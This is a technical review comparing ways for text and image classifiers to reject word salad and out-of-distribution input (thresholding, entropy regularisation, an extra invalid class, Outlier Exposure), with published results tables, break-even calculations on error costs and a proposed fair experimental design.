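The extra class did better on both measures, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing a network. One version of the detector learned from far fewer supported requests, and the other learned mostly from Wikipedia sentences that look nothing like requests.

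Qian, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*, found a trade-off instead. They work on IBM's platform for building virtual assistants and tested several designs on eight collections of requests. The extra class was more accurate than a separate detector on supported requests (90.4% against 86.9%) but caught fewer of the unsupported ones (64.8% against 74.2%). They attribute the misses to overfitting, because the extra class caught far fewer requests from subjects absent from its training examples. Their detector measures the distance to the nearest training example, so being separate is not the only way it differs from the extra class.

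Qian and colleagues got better detection by letting the detector lower the classifier's confidence instead of blocking requests outright:

final confidence = (1 − f(distance)) × confidence

Here f converts the distance to the nearest training example into a reduction in confidence. The system rejects a request if the final confidence is below a threshold (0.2 by default). This version rejected 79.3% of unsupported requests and was 86.4% accurate on supported ones. Its final confidence resembles the product that Bitterwolf and colleagues derived for the extra class, where each valid label's output is the probability that the input is valid multiplied by the probability of the label.

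The unsupported requests in both text experiments are mostly meaningful, so neither shows which design is better at catching nonsense.

### Earlier uses of an extra class

Researchers added such a class to neural networks before they used it to detect invalid text. Zhang and LeCun (2015), in *Universum Prescription*, wanted to reduce errors on ordinary images by training on unlabelled images that belong to none of the classes. They took the idea of a "universum", a set of examples from the same domain but outside all the classes, from work by Vladimir Vapnik in 1998 and later work on support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. They compared three ways of using these images:

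| Treatment of the unlabelled images | Test error, CIFAR-10 | Test error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None used | 7.0% | 37.6% |
| Equal probabilities for all classes | 7.6% | 36.2% |
| Extra class with its own weights ("dustbin class") | 6.7% | 32.8% |
| Extra class with a fixed score of 0 ("background class") | 8.4% | 40.6% |

The dustbin class works like the invalid class of Gupta and colleagues. It performed best of the three, which Zhang and LeCun suggest is probably because its weights can adapt to the unlabelled images. In their experiments, each training example had a 20% chance of being unlabelled. When they raised this share above a certain point, training collapsed and errors rose on both the training and the test images. Their mathematical argument for the method covers shares of up to 50%, whereas 4.5 invalid texts per valid one is a share of 82%.

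The method also failed when the unlabelled images might have belonged to the classes. On STL-10, another image collection, the dustbin class raised the error from 31.2% to 36.6% with the collection's unlabelled images, but lowered it to 28.0% with images from a much larger outside source. Altered texts carry a similar risk because some, especially the translation system's outputs, are comprehensible and may have a correct label.

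Text researchers have also generated artificial examples for the extra class. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, make them from the vectors that BERT computes for requests with two different intents:

h = θ × h_1 + (1 − θ) × h_2

They draw θ at random between 0 and 1, so the new vector h lies between the vectors of the two requests. They label it K+1, although no text corresponds to it. They also add real sentences from unrelated sources, such as film and business reviews, and train with cross-entropy. The trained classifier then takes the top label, without a threshold.

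One test used the requests that Larson and colleagues had collected, with a quarter of the intents as known classes and the rest treated as foreign. Without artificial examples, overall accuracy was 19.8%, because about 80% of the test requests were foreign and the classifier could not reject them. Adding only unrelated sentences raised accuracy to 37.6%, adding only mixed vectors raised it to 82.0%, and adding both raised it to 88.4%. The training batches had roughly five artificial examples for each real request. This share of 83% was close to the share of foreign requests in the test, so the top-label rule needed almost no correction for the difference.

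Adding more mixtures can lower accuracy, as happened on banking requests when each batch had 5,000 mixtures for 100 real requests. Zhan and colleagues suspect that some mixtures fall inside a known class. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) reuses the method but limits θ to a specified range. Neither paper tests scrambled text. Mixtures may not prepare a classifier for it, because they lie between classes, whereas RoBERTa's confident labels for shuffled texts suggest that these often lie well inside one.

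*Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo, 2023) describes the later method closest to that of Gupta and colleagues. The researchers cut texts into pieces of one, two or three words, shuffle the pieces and label the results "invalid", using one invalid example for every valid one. After training on MNLI, BERT rejected 99.5% of hypotheses with single words shuffled, 97.4% with two-word pieces and 94.8% with three-word pieces. The last figure is high given that half of the hypotheses have nine words or fewer, and so at most three such pieces. BERT wrongly rejected 1.36% of valid pairs. At that rate, if 2% of 10,000 inputs were invalid and BERT caught 97% of them, it would reject 194 invalid inputs and 133 valid ones.

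Learning to reject shuffled text also made BERT rely less on words shared by the premise and hypothesis. Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested this on pairs in which the hypothesis is a continuous piece of the premise but does not follow from it. In an invented example, the premise is "The dog near the child slept" and the hypothesis is "The child slept". Ordinary BERT recognised 0.6% of these pairs as not entailed, and BERT with the extra class recognised 38.1%.

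Training BERT to detect shuffled text did not help when the final task had no "invalid" label. Al-Negheimish and colleagues first trained BERT to tell shuffled Wikipedia sentences from normal ones, then used it in a system that answers questions about a passage. The system still gave shuffled inputs the same answers as the originals.

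## Which method does best when all three are tested on the same data?

Gupta and colleagues tested all three methods on the same five datasets, with invalid texts from all nine transformations. The invalid class caught the most invalid text on every dataset. The untreated classifier never rejects anything, so its detection rate is zero. The other detection rates, in percent, are:

| Dataset | Thresholding | Entropy regularisation with threshold | Invalid class |
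|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 57.95 | 89.22 | 97.10 |
| SNLI | 54.68 | 93.54 | 98.41 |
| QQP | 29.20 | 88.72 | 95.24 |
| MRPC | 36.82 | 99.43 | 99.78 |
| SST-2 | 35.79 | 95.41 | 96.35 |
| Average | 42.9 | 93.3 | 97.4 |

Clean accuracy, also in percent, differs much less:

| Dataset | Untreated | Thresholding | Entropy regularisation with threshold | Invalid class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.31 | 83.40 | 86.11 | 85.44 |
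| SNLI | 90.9 | 88.01 | 89.65 | 90.88 |
| QQP | 90.7 | 90.25 | 90.29 | 90.08 |
| MRPC | 89.46 | 89.46 | 88.24 | 88.73 |
| SST-2 | 94.04 | 90.37 | 92.66 | 92.78 |
| Average | 90.5 | 88.3 | 89.4 | 89.6 |

(Another table in the paper gives the untreated QQP classifier an accuracy of 94.04%. That is exactly the SST-2 figure, so it is probably a copying error.)

Out of 1,000 invalid texts, thresholding would miss 571 on average, entropy regularisation 67 and the invalid class 26. Clean accuracy falls by an average of 2.2 points with thresholding, 1.1 with entropy regularisation and 0.9 with the invalid class. Thresholding does worst on both measures on MNLI, SNLI and SST-2.

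The choice between the invalid class and entropy regularisation is less clear. The invalid class has higher clean accuracy on SNLI, MRPC and SST-2, but lower on MNLI and QQP. On SST-2 it labelled only one more review out of 872 correctly, and on MRPC only two more pairs out of 408.

### Training examples matter more than the extra label

Entropy regularisation catches 50 percentage points more invalid text than thresholding, and the extra "invalid" label catches 4 points more than entropy regularisation. The entropy-regularised classifier also rejects by a confidence threshold, so the 50 points must come from its extra training on invalid examples. The other 4 points may not all be due to the label, because the cross-entropy loss used to train it also corrects confident mistakes more strongly than the entropy term does.

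A proof by Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) in *SCOD* gives a theoretical reason to expect invalid examples to matter this much. No algorithm trained only on valid data can guarantee a nearly optimal rejection rule for every kind of foreign input, however much valid data it has. Suppose the foreign inputs could be either shuffled sentences or requests on a new subject. The valid training data would be the same in both cases, so an algorithm can't use them to determine which rejection rule is needed. The proof doesn't rule out success on a particular kind of input, and thresholding caught 43% of the invalid texts without training on any.

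A similar comparison on images gives the same ranking. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* trained classifiers to sort photographs of apple leaves into five classes (four diseases and "healthy"). Two of the methods also used the same 1,600 unrelated images in training. The tests used images of cars, textures and flowers, none of which appeared in training.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers |
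|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 93.4% | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Independent yes-or-no output for each class | 94.2% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Outlier Exposure | 93.6% | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Extra class | 94.4% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

Outlier Exposure raised the average AUROC from 56% to 88%, and the extra class raised it to almost 100%. But the classifier with the extra class also used independent yes-or-no outputs, which had raised the average to 80% without any outlier images. Its training also started from general-purpose weights, while Outlier Exposure fine-tuned the ordinary classifier at a low learning rate. So the 12-point advantage over Outlier Exposure reflects several changes, not just the extra class.

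### Does the invalid class cost accuracy?

Adding an invalid class left accuracy on valid text unchanged on SNLI but lowered it by 1.87 points on MNLI, 1.26 on SST-2, 0.73 on MRPC and 0.62 on QQP. In the abstract of *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta and colleagues nevertheless claim robustness to invalid text "without a drop in performance". They note that entropy regularisation sometimes lowers accuracy by over a point, which they take as a sign of a trade-off, but its largest drop, 1.38 points, is smaller than the invalid class's drop on MNLI.

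Some of these losses could be due to chance. Fine-tuning the same network with two different random seeds gives slightly different classifiers, because the seed determines the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.93 points on MRPC, 0.71 on SST-2 and 0.07 on QQP. For the difference between two independent runs, the standard deviation is √2 times as large, or about 1.3, 1.0 and 0.1 points. Compared with these figures, the loss on MRPC is well within the range of chance variation, the loss on SST-2 could be chance, and the loss on QQP is probably real. This is only a rough guide, since the classifiers with an invalid class used the smaller RoBERTa-base and started from already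 fine-tuned weights.

The size of the test set also affects how small a difference can be reliably detected. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated the smallest improvement over the best models of the time that a comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting. It was 0.67 points on the 9,796 test pairs of MNLI and 1.02 points on the 1,821 test reviews of SST-2. The MNLI validation set is about as large as the test set, so the loss of 1.87 points is well above the limit. The SST-2 validation set is less than half the size of the test set, which raises the limit to roughly 1.5 points, so the observed loss of 1.26 points falls below it.

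The SST-2 loss amounts to 11 reviews. Whether that is significant depends on how often the two classifiers differ, as McNemar's test shows. Let n_1 be the number of reviews that only the untreated classifier labels correctly, and n_2 the number that only the classifier with the invalid class labels correctly. The test computes

(n_1 − n_2)² / (n_1 + n_2)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. If n_1 is 16 and n_2 is 5, the result is 5.8. If they are 31 and 20, the difference is still 11 but the result is only 2.4. The published accuracies give the difference between n_1 and n_2 but not their sum.

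### How common must invalid text be?

A method that catches more invalid text but loses some accuracy is worthwhile only if there is enough invalid text to catch. Let q be the share of inputs that are invalid, A the clean accuracy and D the detection rate. If all errors count equally, the share of inputs that the classifier handles correctly is

(1 − q) × A + q × D

On MNLI, the invalid class loses 1.87 points on valid pairs compared with the untreated classifier and gains 97.10 points on invalid ones. The two methods break even when

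(1 − q) × 1.87 = q × 97.10

This gives odds q / (1 − q) of 0.0193, so q is about 1.9%. If fewer than 1.9% of the inputs are invalid, the untreated classifier makes fewer errors overall, although it rejects nothing.

The invalid class scores 0.67 points lower than entropy regularisation on valid pairs (85.44 against 86.11) and 7.88 points higher on invalid ones (97.10 against 89.22). The two methods therefore do equally well overall when the ratio of invalid to valid inputs is 0.67 / 7.88 = 0.085, which means about 7.8% of inputs are invalid. Entropy regularisation does better than the untreated classifier above 1.3%, so it is the best choice on MNLI when between 1.3% and 7.8% of inputs are invalid.

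| Invalid share of MNLI inputs | Untreated | Thresholding | Entropy regularisation with threshold | Invalid class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **86.4%** | 83.1% | 86.1% | 85.6% |
| 3% | 84.7% | 82.6% | **86.2%** | 85.8% |
| 10% | 78.6% | 80.9% | 86.4% | **86.6%** |
| 50% | 43.7% | 70.7% | 87.7% | **91.3%** |

The break-even points are lower on the other datasets. On SNLI, the invalid class is best at almost any rate because it loses no accuracy. On SST-2, it is best above 1.3%. On QQP, entropy regularisation is best between about 0.5% and 3.1%, and the invalid class is best above that. On MRPC, thresholding is best up to 1.1% because it lost no accuracy, but this depends on a difference of three pairs.

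All these figures come from classifiers with fixed settings. Someone who expects 1% invalid text could keep the invalid class but require a higher probability before rejecting, as in the correction for how common invalid text is. That should recover some of the lost accuracy and lower the break-even point. The 1.9% figure comes from a classifier trained on 4.5 invalid examples for every valid one, and a different mixture could change it.

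### When some errors cost more than others

Suppose that accepting an invalid text costs w times as much as an error on a valid one. The gain on invalid text then counts w times, and the break-even condition on MNLI becomes

(1 − q) × 1.87 = w × q × 97.10

The break-even odds are thus divided by w.

| Cost of accepting an invalid text (w) | Invalid class beats untreated above | Invalid class beats entropy regularisation above |
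|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 46% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 0.19% | 0.84% |

A high w might suit a system that approves payments from scanned letters, because labelling an unreadable page could trigger a payment. A system that counts opinions in millions of reviews might work well with a low w, since labelling a few nonsense reviews does little harm.

Cost and frequency also combine in this way in the best possible rejection rule. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, give separate costs to rejecting a valid input (ε_1), labelling a foreign one (ε_2) and correctly rejecting a foreign one (ε_3). They prove that it is best to reject an input x when

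r(x) + (ε_2 − ε_3) × π / (1 − π) × g(x) > ε_1

Here r(x) is the expected loss from giving x its best label if x is valid, π is the share of foreign inputs, and g(x) is how many times more probable x is among foreign inputs than among valid ones. Making the penalty for a missed foreign input ten times as large has the same effect as making the odds of foreign input, π / (1 − π), ten times as high, because the two are multiplied together. If there is no foreign input, π is zero and only Chow's rule remains. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) also defines risk with explicit parameters for the mix of inputs and the relative penalties for errors.

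Clean accuracy also counts a rejected valid text as a full error, though rejection may do much less harm than a wrong label if a person reads every rejected text. Suppose rejecting a valid text counts as 0.2 of an error and rejecting an invalid text counts as zero. Out of 100 valid MNLI pairs, the untreated classifier mislabels 12.69, and the classifier with the invalid class mislabels or rejects 14.56. If R of those 14.56 are rejections, the second classifier's weighted error is 14.56 − 0.8R, which falls below 12.69 once R exceeds 2.3. The invalid class would then be worthwhile on MNLI even if there were no invalid text, because the classifier would be rejecting enough pairs that it might otherwise mislabel.

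Gupta and colleagues don't report R. If it matched the 1.36% in Al-Negheimish and colleagues' version, the penalty on valid pairs would be 13.47 and the break-even point would fall from 1.9% to 0.8%.

### Limits of the design

Thresholding had a disadvantage because its classifier never trained on invalid text and used invalid examples only to choose the threshold. Its poor result shows that an ordinary classifier's confidence is a weak signal, but the invalid-class method differs in both its training data and its way of rejecting input, so comparing the two can't separate those effects. The other two classifiers also trained for two or three more epochs, in which they saw the valid examples again. Without a classifier that trained equally long on valid text alone, we can't tell how much of any change in clean accuracy is due to the invalid examples. On SNLI, for example, wrong rejections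 could have lowered accuracy while the extra training raised it.

The invalid test texts came from the same nine transformations as the invalid training texts. A classifier could therefore score well by learning the signs of each transformation, such as alphabetical order, without learning what makes texts invalid in general. Gupta and colleagues also tested classifiers on transformations absent from training and found that protection can carry over, but they tested only the invalid-class method this way, so the results cannot rank the three methods.

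A pooled detection rate can also hide an almost complete failure on one transformation. If the nine transformations each supply an equal share of the test, entropy regularisation's miss rate of 10.8% on MNLI could mean that it misses about 97% of the texts from one transformation and none from the others. The invalid class's miss rate of 2.9% could likewise mean that it misses about 26% of the texts from one transformation and none from the others.

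A detection rate of 100% isn't necessarily ideal either. The crowd workers judged about 7% of the altered texts valid, averaged over the nine transformations, so a similar share of the test may be comprehensible. That share is larger than the 4-point average difference between entropy regularisation and the invalid class, so part of the difference could come from rejecting texts that people understand. The 7% is uncertain, though, because the workers also rejected some untouched sentences.

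The comparison reports clean accuracy and detection for only one setting of each method, and the methods differ on both. On MNLI, entropy regularisation has 0.67 points more clean accuracy than the invalid class but catches 7.9 points less invalid text. Raising its threshold would lower its accuracy and increase detection, perhaps enough to close the gap. The threshold could have been higher, because the search allowed a three-point loss of accuracy and the regularised classifier lost only 1.2.

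Clean accuracy also doesn't measure how many valid texts a method rejects. The classifier with the invalid class gets 9.12% of valid SNLI pairs wrong. Any share of these errors could be rejections, from none to all, and that share matters to users whose valid texts might be rejected. Al-Negheimish and colleagues show that the rejection rate is easy to report. On their classification tasks, it ranges from 0.36% on RTE, another collection of premise–hypothesis pairs, to 2.30% on the grammar task CoLA, averaged over three random seeds.

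The three-way comparison gives a single figure for each result, with no measure of variation between runs. This matters little for the large gap between thresholding and the other two methods, but more for the difference between entropy regularisation and the invalid class on SST-2, where detection differs by 0.94 points and clean accuracy by a single review.

### A fair experiment

In a fair comparison, every classifier would start from the same fine-tuned network and train for the same number of steps. One would train only on valid text. The others would also train on one shared set of invalid texts, and would differ only in whether they learn to raise their entropy, give equal probabilities or choose the label "invalid" for those texts. Comparing the first classifier with the others would measure the value of invalid examples, and comparing the others with one another would measure the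 value of the label. A separate detector trained on the same texts would show whether the classifier itself needs to change.

Each classifier would then get a threshold that rejects the same share of held-out valid text, say 1%. A classifier with an invalid label can have a threshold too. *DROID* (2025), a system for detecting unsupported requests, trains with K+1 labels but accepts a request only if the most probable ordinary label reaches a threshold, which the researchers set using valid requests alone. In *SCOD*, Franc and colleagues also compare methods at a fixed acceptance rate of 90% of valid inputs. When the false-rejection rates are equal, the detection rates can be compared directly, and the remaining differences in clean accuracy show how well each classifier labels the text it accepts.

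MRPC is too small to set a 1% rejection threshold precisely. One percent of its 408 validation pairs is only four pairs, so a threshold that rejects four of them could easily reject 0.5% or 2% of new text. The threshold can be set much more precisely on MNLI and QQP, which have 9,815 and 40,430 validation pairs.

The invalid test texts should include some made with transformations not used in training, as well as naturally occurring nonsense such as random keystrokes and badly scanned pages. Human judges should remove any texts that are still comprehensible, and the detection rate should be reported separately for each kind of invalid text.

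Every method would need several runs with different seeds, and researchers should decide beforehand how to treat failed runs. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-large on MRPC 625 times, changing only the seeds. Some runs did little better than always predicting the more common label. Leaving such runs out would make an unstable method look better than it is. That is a risk here because training with invalid examples has already made some classifiers give every text the same label. Within each run, McNemar's test can compare two classifiers on the same valid texts.

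Finally, the researchers should state what share of the input they assume is invalid and how heavily they weight each kind of error. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen ways of estimating a classifier's uncertainty and found that some ranked near the top for one task and near the bottom for another. For rejecting invalid text, a graph of total weighted error against the share of invalid input would show where each method is best and let readers look up their own case.

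## Is the invalid class better than the entropy penalty in general?

Gupta and colleagues found that the invalid class caught about four percentage points more word salad than entropy regularisation. Experiments on other kinds of foreign input have given mixed results. In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues introduced Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier to give equal probabilities to all classes on outliers. They also tried a "reject class" and found it "not as competitive". Thulasidasan and colleagues found in 2021 that an extra class usually did better than Outlier Exposure. In 2022, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained both kinds of classifier in the same way and found little difference.

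Hendrycks and colleagues call their reject class less competitive but give no figures for it, so we can't tell how far behind it was. They also call a classifier with an independent yes-or-no output for each class less competitive. After outlier training, that classifier's AUROC on CIFAR-10 images was 97.1%, compared with 97.8% for a softmax classifier, so the reject class may also have been only slightly behind.

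Another argument against the extra class, which Thulasidasan and colleagues take from earlier papers, is geometric. The score for "invalid" is a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the input inside the network, so the label is chosen only when this representation points roughly in the direction of the label's weights. But foreign inputs can differ from valid ones in many directions. Equal probabilities only require the valid labels to have equal scores, which can happen in many parts of the representation space. The argument would be stronger if the representation were fixed, but training changes it, so the network can learn to move very different outliers to the same place.

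The extra class needs no weight λ for the outlier term, which Thulasidasan and colleagues cite as an advantage. But the developer still has to decide how many invalid examples to include, and doubling their number has the same effect on the total loss as doubling their weight.

### What an ideal classifier would learn

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what each method would produce with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. Let p(i|x) be the probability that text x is valid (the i stands for "in-distribution"), and let m again be the probability of its most likely label if it is valid. An ideal classifier with an invalid class offers two scores for deciding whether to keep a text:

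s_1 = p(i|x)

s_2 = p(i|x) × m

The score s_1 is one minus the probability of "invalid", and s_2 is the highest probability of any valid label. After Outlier Exposure there is no "invalid" label, and the usual score is confidence. For an ideal classifier with K labels, confidence equals

s_3 = p(i|x) × m + (1 − p(i|x)) / K

If many training texts looked exactly like x, a share p(i|x) of them would be valid and have their own label as the target. The others would have a target of 1/K for every label. Cross-entropy over these texts is lowest when the output equals their average target, which is s_3 for the most likely label.

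In an invented example, a classifier receives two premise–hypothesis pairs. The first is good English but ambiguous. The classifier gives it a 98% chance of being valid and, if it is valid, a 45% chance of being neutral, 45% of being contradiction and 10% of being entailment. In the second pair, the hypothesis is a jumble of words, many of them from the premise. The classifier gives this pair a 35% chance of being valid and, if it is valid, a 99% chance of being entailment.

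| | Ambiguous valid pair | Word salad |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being valid | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| Top label's probability if valid | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| s_1 (invalid class) | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| s_2 (invalid class, best valid label) | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| s_3 (Outlier Exposure, confidence) | 0.45 | 0.56 |

With an invalid class, any threshold on s_1 between 0.35 and 0.98 keeps the ambiguous pair and rejects the salad. Taking the top label works too, because "invalid" has a probability of only 0.02 for the ambiguous pair but 0.65 for the salad. After Outlier Exposure, every confidence threshold high enough to reject the salad also rejects the ambiguous pair.

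Confidence falls when a text is ambiguous and also when it is probably invalid. Both s_3 and s_2 combine these effects in a single number, but ambiguity affects s_2 less. In the example, s_3 ranks the salad above the valid pair whenever the probability of the valid pair's top label is below 0.57. For s_2, this happens only below 0.35, which is close to the minimum of one third.

The example depends on the classifier being uncertain whether the salad is valid. If it gave the salad less than a 17% chance of being valid, s_3 would rank the two pairs correctly. A classifier trained on shuffled text should give most shuffled text a lower chance than that, so the problem mainly affects borderline cases.

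The theoretical advantage of the invalid class over Outlier Exposure also depends on the number of labels. The last part of s_3, (1 − p(i|x)) / K, shrinks as K grows, and s_3 then approaches s_2. With 150 labels and the same probabilities, s_3 would be 0.44 for the ambiguous text and 0.35 for the salad, which is the right order. The advantage is therefore largest on tasks with few labels, such as MNLI with three and SST-2 with two.

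### How far the theory reaches

The formula for s_3 holds for ideal classifiers trained towards equal probabilities. Gupta and colleagues used the entropy term instead, which the proof doesn't cover. Minimising their loss numerically for the two invented pairs, with equal weight on valid and invalid examples, gives a confidence of 0.45 for the ambiguous pair and 0.56 for the salad. These match the values for Outlier Exposure to two decimals. If each invalid example counts a tenth as much as a valid one, in line with the weight of 0.1 that Gupta and colleagues chose, the salad's confidence rises to 0.96.

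Part of the problem is that confidence, as a score, ignores all labels but the top one. Hendrycks and colleagues tested another score, the cross-entropy between equal probabilities and the output, which Outlier Exposure also minimises on outliers. This score is lowest, at ln K, when all K labels are equally probable, and it rises when any label has a very low probability. After Outlier Exposure, the ideal outputs are 0.448, 0.448 and 0.105 for the ambiguous pair and 0.563, 0.218 and 0.218 for the salad. The ambiguous pair scores higher (1.29) than the salad (1.21) because entailment gets a probability of only 0.105, so a threshold between the two scores rejects only the salad.

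When the threshold was set to catch 95% of outliers, the alternative score reduced the share of ordinary images wrongly rejected from 14.0% to 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, but only from 9.5% to 9.0% on CIFAR-10, which has ten. With two labels, the score can't help because it ranks texts in the same order as confidence does.

No score based on the valid classes' probabilities can distinguish a completely ambiguous valid input, like the perfectly mixed film review, from an invalid one. In an example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a classifier identifies which country issued a one-euro coin, but some photos show only the side that all countries share. After Outlier Exposure with poker chips as outliers, the classifier gives every country the same probability for both these photos and the chips, whereas an extra class would separate them.

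However, the theory shows that s_1 is the best possible score only if the invalid inputs in use resemble those in training. They did in the word-salad comparison, where Gupta and colleagues used the same nine transformations for training and testing. Otherwise, the learned estimate of p(i|x) may be badly wrong, and checking the valid labels' probabilities as well can help. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend s_2 when a developer doesn't know what invalid inputs to expect.

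### Results on text

Hendrycks and colleagues trained small recurrent text classifiers for five epochs in the ordinary way, then for only two with Wikipedia sentences. They took the test outliers from ten other sources, including emails, restaurant reviews and image descriptions. The table shows the share of ordinary texts wrongly rejected when the threshold catches 90% of the outliers, averaged over ten runs.

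| Task | Ordinary training | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, 20 subjects | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| Questions (TREC), 50 types | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| Film reviews (SST) | 74.9% | 27.3% |

After Outlier Exposure, the share of wrongly rejected texts was still highest for film reviews, which have the fewest labels. This fits the theory, but the film-review classifier was also the worst of the three before this training.

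Thulasidasan and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same three tasks, with Wikipedia sentences as class K+1, and used the probability of that class as the score. They compared their results with the published ones for Outlier Exposure on five of the ten sources. The table gives the AUROC in percent, with Outlier Exposure first and the extra class second.

| Outliers | Newsgroup posts | Questions | Film reviews |
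|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI hypotheses | 95.1 / 98.3 | 98.1 / 97.0 | 86.8 / 92.2 |
| IMDB film reviews | 93.5 / 99.2 | 99.4 / 100.0 | 85.9 / 99.4 |
| Image descriptions (Multi30K) | 97.3 / 99.5 | 99.7 / 97.6 | 88.3 / 70.7 |
| Sentences from a translation test (WMT16) | 98.8 / 99.3 | 99.8 / 99.9 | 92.9 / 90.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8 / 99.6 | 99.7 / 99.0 | 92.7 / 99.7 |
| Average | 96.5 / 99.2 | 99.3 / 98.7 | 89.3 / 90.5 |

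The extra class does better in ten of the fifteen comparisons, including all five on newsgroup posts. One of the ten, on TREC questions with WMT16 sentences as outliers, is doubtful. Thulasidasan and colleagues report an AUROC of 99.94% for it, but they also report that catching 95% of the outliers means wrongly rejecting 4.67% of the questions. At that rate, the AUROC can be at most 99.77%, slightly below the 99.8% of Outlier Exposure.

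The averages for film reviews are hard to interpret because the extra class has its two largest leads on IMDB and Yelp. Both contain reviews that praise or criticise something, so "positive" and "negative" apply, and there is little reason for a film-review classifier to reject them. On the other three sources, where neither label applies to most of the text, Outlier Exposure averages 89.3% and the extra class 84.5%.

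The extra class does worse on these sources mainly because of the image descriptions, where its AUROC is 70.7%, compared with 88.3% for Outlier Exposure. Thulasidasan and colleagues don't explain this failure. The subject matter can't be the whole reason, because SNLI hypotheses also describe everyday scenes and the extra class detected those well.

The two sets of experiments differ in more than the extra label. Hendrycks and colleagues filtered out low-quality Wikipedia sentences and found that making the outliers more like the ordinary text improved detection considerably. Without this step, a network may learn to recognise outliers by superficial clues. Thulasidasan and colleagues mention no such filter, but they removed neutral film reviews from the training data, which Hendrycks and colleagues don't mention doing.

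The paper by Thulasidasan and colleagues also contains a mismatch in the false-alarm rates. It lists the share of ordinary texts wrongly rejected when the threshold catches 95% of outliers (FPR95). But all fifteen of its text figures for Outlier Exposure are identical to those that Hendrycks and colleagues published for a threshold that catches only 90% (FPR90). Catching more outliers can only increase the number of wrong rejections, so the comparison makes Outlier Exposure look better than it should. It therefore understates the extra class's lead where that class has the lower rate, and exaggerates its deficit where it has the higher one. On film reviews with image descriptions, the rates are 70.9% for the extra class and 33.0% for Outlier Exposure, and some of that difference comes from the stricter threshold. The mismatch doesn't affect the table above, because AUROC doesn't depend on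 a threshold.

The details of training can greatly affect how well Outlier Exposure works. In *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019) developed a later version that replaces the cross-entropy on outliers with the sum of the absolute differences between each probability and 1/K. They also added a term that keeps average confidence on ordinary training examples close to the training accuracy. On film reviews, these changes raised the AUROC over all ten sources from 89.3% to 93.8% and lowered the share of wrongly rejected reviews from 27.3% to 17.9%. The 4.5-point gain in AUROC is much larger than the 1.2-point average difference between the extra class and Outlier Exposure on that task.

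The result is surprising given the entropy term's weak gradient. For a confident output with top probability p, the sum of absolute differences equals 2p − 2/K, and its gradient for the top score is 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.98 this gradient is 0.04, compared with 0.09 for the entropy term and 0.65 for the original Outlier Exposure loss. So a loss can work well even if it barely corrects the most confident mistakes, at least when combined with a term that discourages overconfidence from the start.

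Papadopoulos and colleagues also report how their method affects accuracy, though only for images. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 71.3% with the new outlier term alone and to 73.1% with both terms. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 94.7% to 92.7% and 93.9%, respectively. These drops are larger than those for Gupta and colleagues' entropy-regularised text classifiers, but the tasks are so different that we can infer little about how much accuracy the method would lose on text.

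### Equal training on images

Thulasidasan and colleagues report that the extra class beat Outlier Exposure much more clearly on images than on text. When a CIFAR-100 classifier was set to reject 95% of the photos from LSUN, a collection of scenes, it also rejected 57.5% of valid images with Outlier Exposure and 9.3% with the extra class. They again took the Outlier Exposure figures from the original paper, so differences in training could explain the gap.

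Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such differences by training both kinds of classifier with the same network, for the same 100 epochs and on the same outliers. These were photographs from the OpenImages collection, with two outliers for every ordinary image. Thresholds were set to accept 95% of ordinary images. Averaged across five combinations of datasets, Outlier Exposure wrongly accepted 19.5% of outliers, and the extra class accepted 19.3% or 19.6%, depending on which of two scores was used. A classifier without outlier training accepted 60.8%. Accuracy on ordinary images was also almost the same. Outlier Exposure reached 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and 77.2% on CIFAR-100, while the extra class reached 95.2% and 77.6%.

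The similar averages conceal large differences between kinds of outlier. The table shows the share of outliers wrongly accepted.

| Ordinary images | Outliers | Outlier Exposure (s_3) | Extra class (s_1) | Extra class (s_2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photos from OpenImages | 3.5% | 0.05% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 9.6% | 2.4% | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 54.1% | 72.0% | 55.2% |
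| CIFAR-100 | New photos from OpenImages | 1.3% | 0.07% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 47.4% | 11.6% | 37.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 93.9% | 84.5% |

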